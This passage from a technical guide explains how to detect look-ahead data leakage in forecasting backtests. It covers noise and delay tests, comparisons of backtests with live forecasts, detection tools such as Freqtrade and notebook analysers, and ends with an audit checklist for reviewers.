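Another group of tests measures forecast accuracy. The simplest replaces the data with white noise but keeps the real dates, gaps and delays. Measured skill should then be close to 0, or slightly below it because the model has to estimate its parameters.

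The test needs enough forecasts to tell a small leak from chance. Over n test days, the correlation between unrelated forecasts and outcomes has a standard error of about 1/√n, or 0.03 for 1,000 days. A 31-day centred average gives a false skill of only 0.03, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.18. Over 1,000 days, that correlation is nearly six standard errors from 0. Over 100 days, it would be less than two standard errors from 0, so the analyst would have to repeat the test with fresh noise.

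Some leaks, such as subtracting the full-record mean, hardly show up in white noise, so it helps to run the test on random walks too, with the last value as the reference forecast.

A noise test checks only the code. It replaces the real data, so it can't detect wrong timestamps or revised values in them. It also can't detect whether a pretrained model was trained on data from the test period, because the noise was not in its training data. The test can also miss a leak in the code if the model is too simple to exploit it, even though a more flexible model used later would.

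It helps to confirm that the leakage tests can fail. Albelali and Ahmed suggest that future studies use controlled leakage to stress-test models, and an analyst can also use it to check the tests. Adding tomorrow's value as an input should make both the truncation test and the noise test fail. If either still passes, it isn't detecting leakage as intended.

### Adding gaps

Deleting values at random shouldn't make forecasts better. If it does, the method that fills the gaps is probably using later values. For the random walk from the interpolation example, again with evenly spaced one-day gaps and only the observed days scored, the MSE changes like this as the share of missing values grows:

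| Share of values missing | Last value carried forward | Linear interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| 33% | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.50 |

On real data, the analyst should score every run on the same days, since some days are harder to forecast than others. A small improvement can have a cause other than leakage, such as the deletion of errors that had made the forecasts worse. The test doesn't detect leaks that don't involve gaps.

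### Delaying each input

To find out which input a model's skill comes from, the analyst can delay one input at a time by a day, refit the model and measure the skill again. The next table shows the results for one-day-ahead forecasts in two cases. In the first, the series is autoregressive with a day-to-day correlation of 0.9, and the input is its latest value. In the second, the series is white noise, and the input is a seven-day centred average.

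| Extra delay | Skill, autoregressive series | Skill, centred average of noise |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 1 day | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| 2 days | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 3 days | 0.43 | 0 |

As the delay increases, the legitimate input gradually loses predictive skill, while the leaked one keeps all of it until the delay reaches three days, which is how far the averaging window extends into the future, and then has none.

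A sudden drop isn't proof of a leak, because many sources publish in batches. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* required forecasts to be available by a set margin before the auction closed. Increasing that margin from zero to two hours usually made no difference, but in summer, five minutes was enough to lose the newest ICON run, leaving one six hours older.

A large loss of accuracy when an input is delayed does not always mean that the original input was too recent to have been available at forecast time. An electricity demand forecast based on the 06:00 GFS run had an average error of 751 megawatts, against 920 for the 00:00 run of the same day, yet forecasts a whole day older were normally only 1.5–3% less accurate. All three weather models showed the same daily pattern, which suggests that the vendor's own processing caused it. With such data, it is safer to test a delay of a full day as well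 as one of a single run.

### Comparing a backtest with live forecasts

After a system has been in use for a while, the analyst can run the backtest over the same dates and compare its forecasts with those the system made live. This comparison tests the data as well as the code, so it can reveal wrong timestamps and overwritten revisions.

Detecting leakage only by comparing live errors with backtest errors takes a long time. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the MSE of n forecasts has a relative standard error of √(2/n), which is 26% after 30 forecasts. Even if the backtest's MSE were known exactly, it would take about 800 live forecasts for a 10% difference to equal two standard errors. The difference could also come from a change in the series.

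Comparing the inputs is much faster. If the baker's live system used 120 for Tuesday's sales and the backtest uses 112, that one row shows the problem. This works only if the live system saves its inputs with the time of each forecast. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* recommends starting now, because the archive can't supply these values later. The comparison doesn't cover dates before the live record began, when delays and revisions may have been different.

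### When a result looks too good

Gogas's forecasting application warns the user when a single predictor reproduces the target. Such a match often indicates a leak, but not always. For example, a hotel's confirmed bookings may predict tomorrow's guests almost perfectly, and the manager already has those bookings today.

*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading systems built on language models, recommends checking whether accuracy falls once the test enforces strict time order. A large fall is good evidence of leakage if nothing else has changed, but in a forward-only test the model often also trains on less data and is scored on different days. The analyst should therefore fix one suspected leak at a time and score the same days before and after each fix. An unexpectedly good result can show where to look, but confirming a leak requires finding a specific value that the pipeline used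 before it would have been available.

### How many leaks the tests find

Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, measured how often several methods find leaks in 53 small pipelines, 33 with a planted leak and 20 without:

| Method | Leaks missed, of 33 | False alarms, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Altering later data at sampled origins | 18 | 0 |
| Comparing shifted windows of data | 33 | 0 |
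| Fonseca's code checker | 0 | 15 |

Some leaks went undetected because they affected only dates between the sampled origins, and others because they involved a threshold that the altered values didn't cross. Comparing windows can also miss a leak, because two windows that both contain the leaked value give the same result.

Fonseca designed these pipelines to defeat the detectors, so the table doesn't show how many leaks each method would miss in ordinary work. In pipelines based on real market data, altering later data exposed four of five leaks. The fifth involved weekly figures, and it didn't change which figure the pipeline used on any of the sampled dates.

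The code checker works out when each value becomes available by reading the code, without running the pipeline. It rejects any forecast that could depend on a value not yet available when the forecast is made. Because it doesn't evaluate the arithmetic, it also rejects harmless code, such as a step that subtracts a future value from itself. Fonseca proves that no program can certify every possible pipeline as free of leakage, but that certification is possible when a fixed schedule determines when each value becomes available. Even then, the checker relies on the schedule it is given, and the pipeline must be written in Fonseca's own notation.

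### Tools for trading strategies and forecasting competitions

Freqtrade, an open-source trading program, has a command that performs a version of the truncation test, described in *Lookahead analysis*. The command runs a full backtest, then a separate one for each purchase and sale, and checks whether the indicators and trading signals stay the same. It then lists the biased signals and indicators. According to the documentation, the command does not check signals that never occur in the backtest. The documentation gives no detection rate.

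Flox's *Detect lookahead bias in a strategy* describes a tool that scans a strategy's code for suspicious patterns without running it, and calls the tool "a heuristic, not a proof". One such pattern is `.shift(-1)`, which moves tomorrow's value to today's row. The scan is quick, but it can flag correct code, because `.shift(-1)` is also a normal way to build training targets, and it can easily miss leaks that take another form.

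*tsdataleaks* (2024) presents an R package for forecasting competitions, where one series may contain another's future. The package compares the last few training values of each series with every stretch of the others and reports high correlations. In one example, the end of series y matches the first five values of series x, so the next five values of x reveal the test values of y. Short stretches also match by chance. Two unrelated stretches of five random values have a correlation above 0.99 or below −0.99 about once in 800 comparisons, and a large competition involves millions.

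### Tools for notebook code

*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) describes a program that checks for leakage in Jupyter notebooks, where data scientists do much of their work. The program traces how data move through the code without running it. It checks for preprocessing done before the data are split, overlap between training and test data, and repeated use of the same test set.

In the study, the program could analyse 94 of 100 randomly chosen notebooks. It gave 41 warnings, 40 of them correct (98% precision), and missed 19 of the 59 real problems (68% recall). A researcher who had labelled the same notebooks by hand also made mistakes, and corrected the labels on seven after reviewing them with a colleague.

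The program reported leakage in 30% of 107,603 notebooks from GitHub. The step that caused a preprocessing leak was on average 293 lines away from the training step, which helps explain why readers overlook it. When the researchers fixed leaks in some notebooks, accuracy often hardly changed.

None of the three patterns involves time order. A notebook that shuffles daily data before splitting them could pass without a warning.

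In *LeakageDetector 2.0*, Truong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built this analysis into an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor and added automatic repairs. They didn't measure its detection rate separately. The repair for preprocessing leaks moves the split ahead of the preprocessing, but their example splits the data with scikit-learn's `train_test_split`, which shuffles the rows by default, so the repaired code would still leak on a time series. In another example, the repaired code prepares new test data but then scores the model on the unprepared copy, so it is worth reading every repair before accepting it.

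Running notebook cells in the wrong order can also cause leakage, as *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) points out. The code in the notebook may then look correct even though it isn't what produced the results.

### An audit list for reviewers

A reviewer often has only the paper and the code. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that rolling-origin code is hard for outsiders to check, because retraining keeps moving data from the test set to the training set, and training and evaluation are difficult to separate. These checks are a practical place to start:

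1. Write down the clock time and time zone of a typical forecast, its horizon, and the time when each input arrived. If the paper doesn't give these, ask for them.
2. Find the line that splits the data and read everything before it. Look for scaling, filling, smoothing, decomposition and variable selection.
3. Search the code for `shift(-`, `center=True`, `bfill`, `interpolate`, `filtfilt`, `smooth` and `shuffle`. Check what each match does before calling it a leak.
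4. Pick one origin and find the newest outcome in its training data. It should have arrived by then.
5. Restart any notebook and run all its cells in order. Check that the published numbers come out.
6. Run the truncation and altered-future tests. If the data are private, use random walks with the same columns and gaps.
7. Compare the test dates with the release date of any pretrained model.
8. Count the methods and settings that the researchers tried, and find out which data they used to choose among them.
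9. List the inputs without publication times or old versions. No test of the code can clear these.
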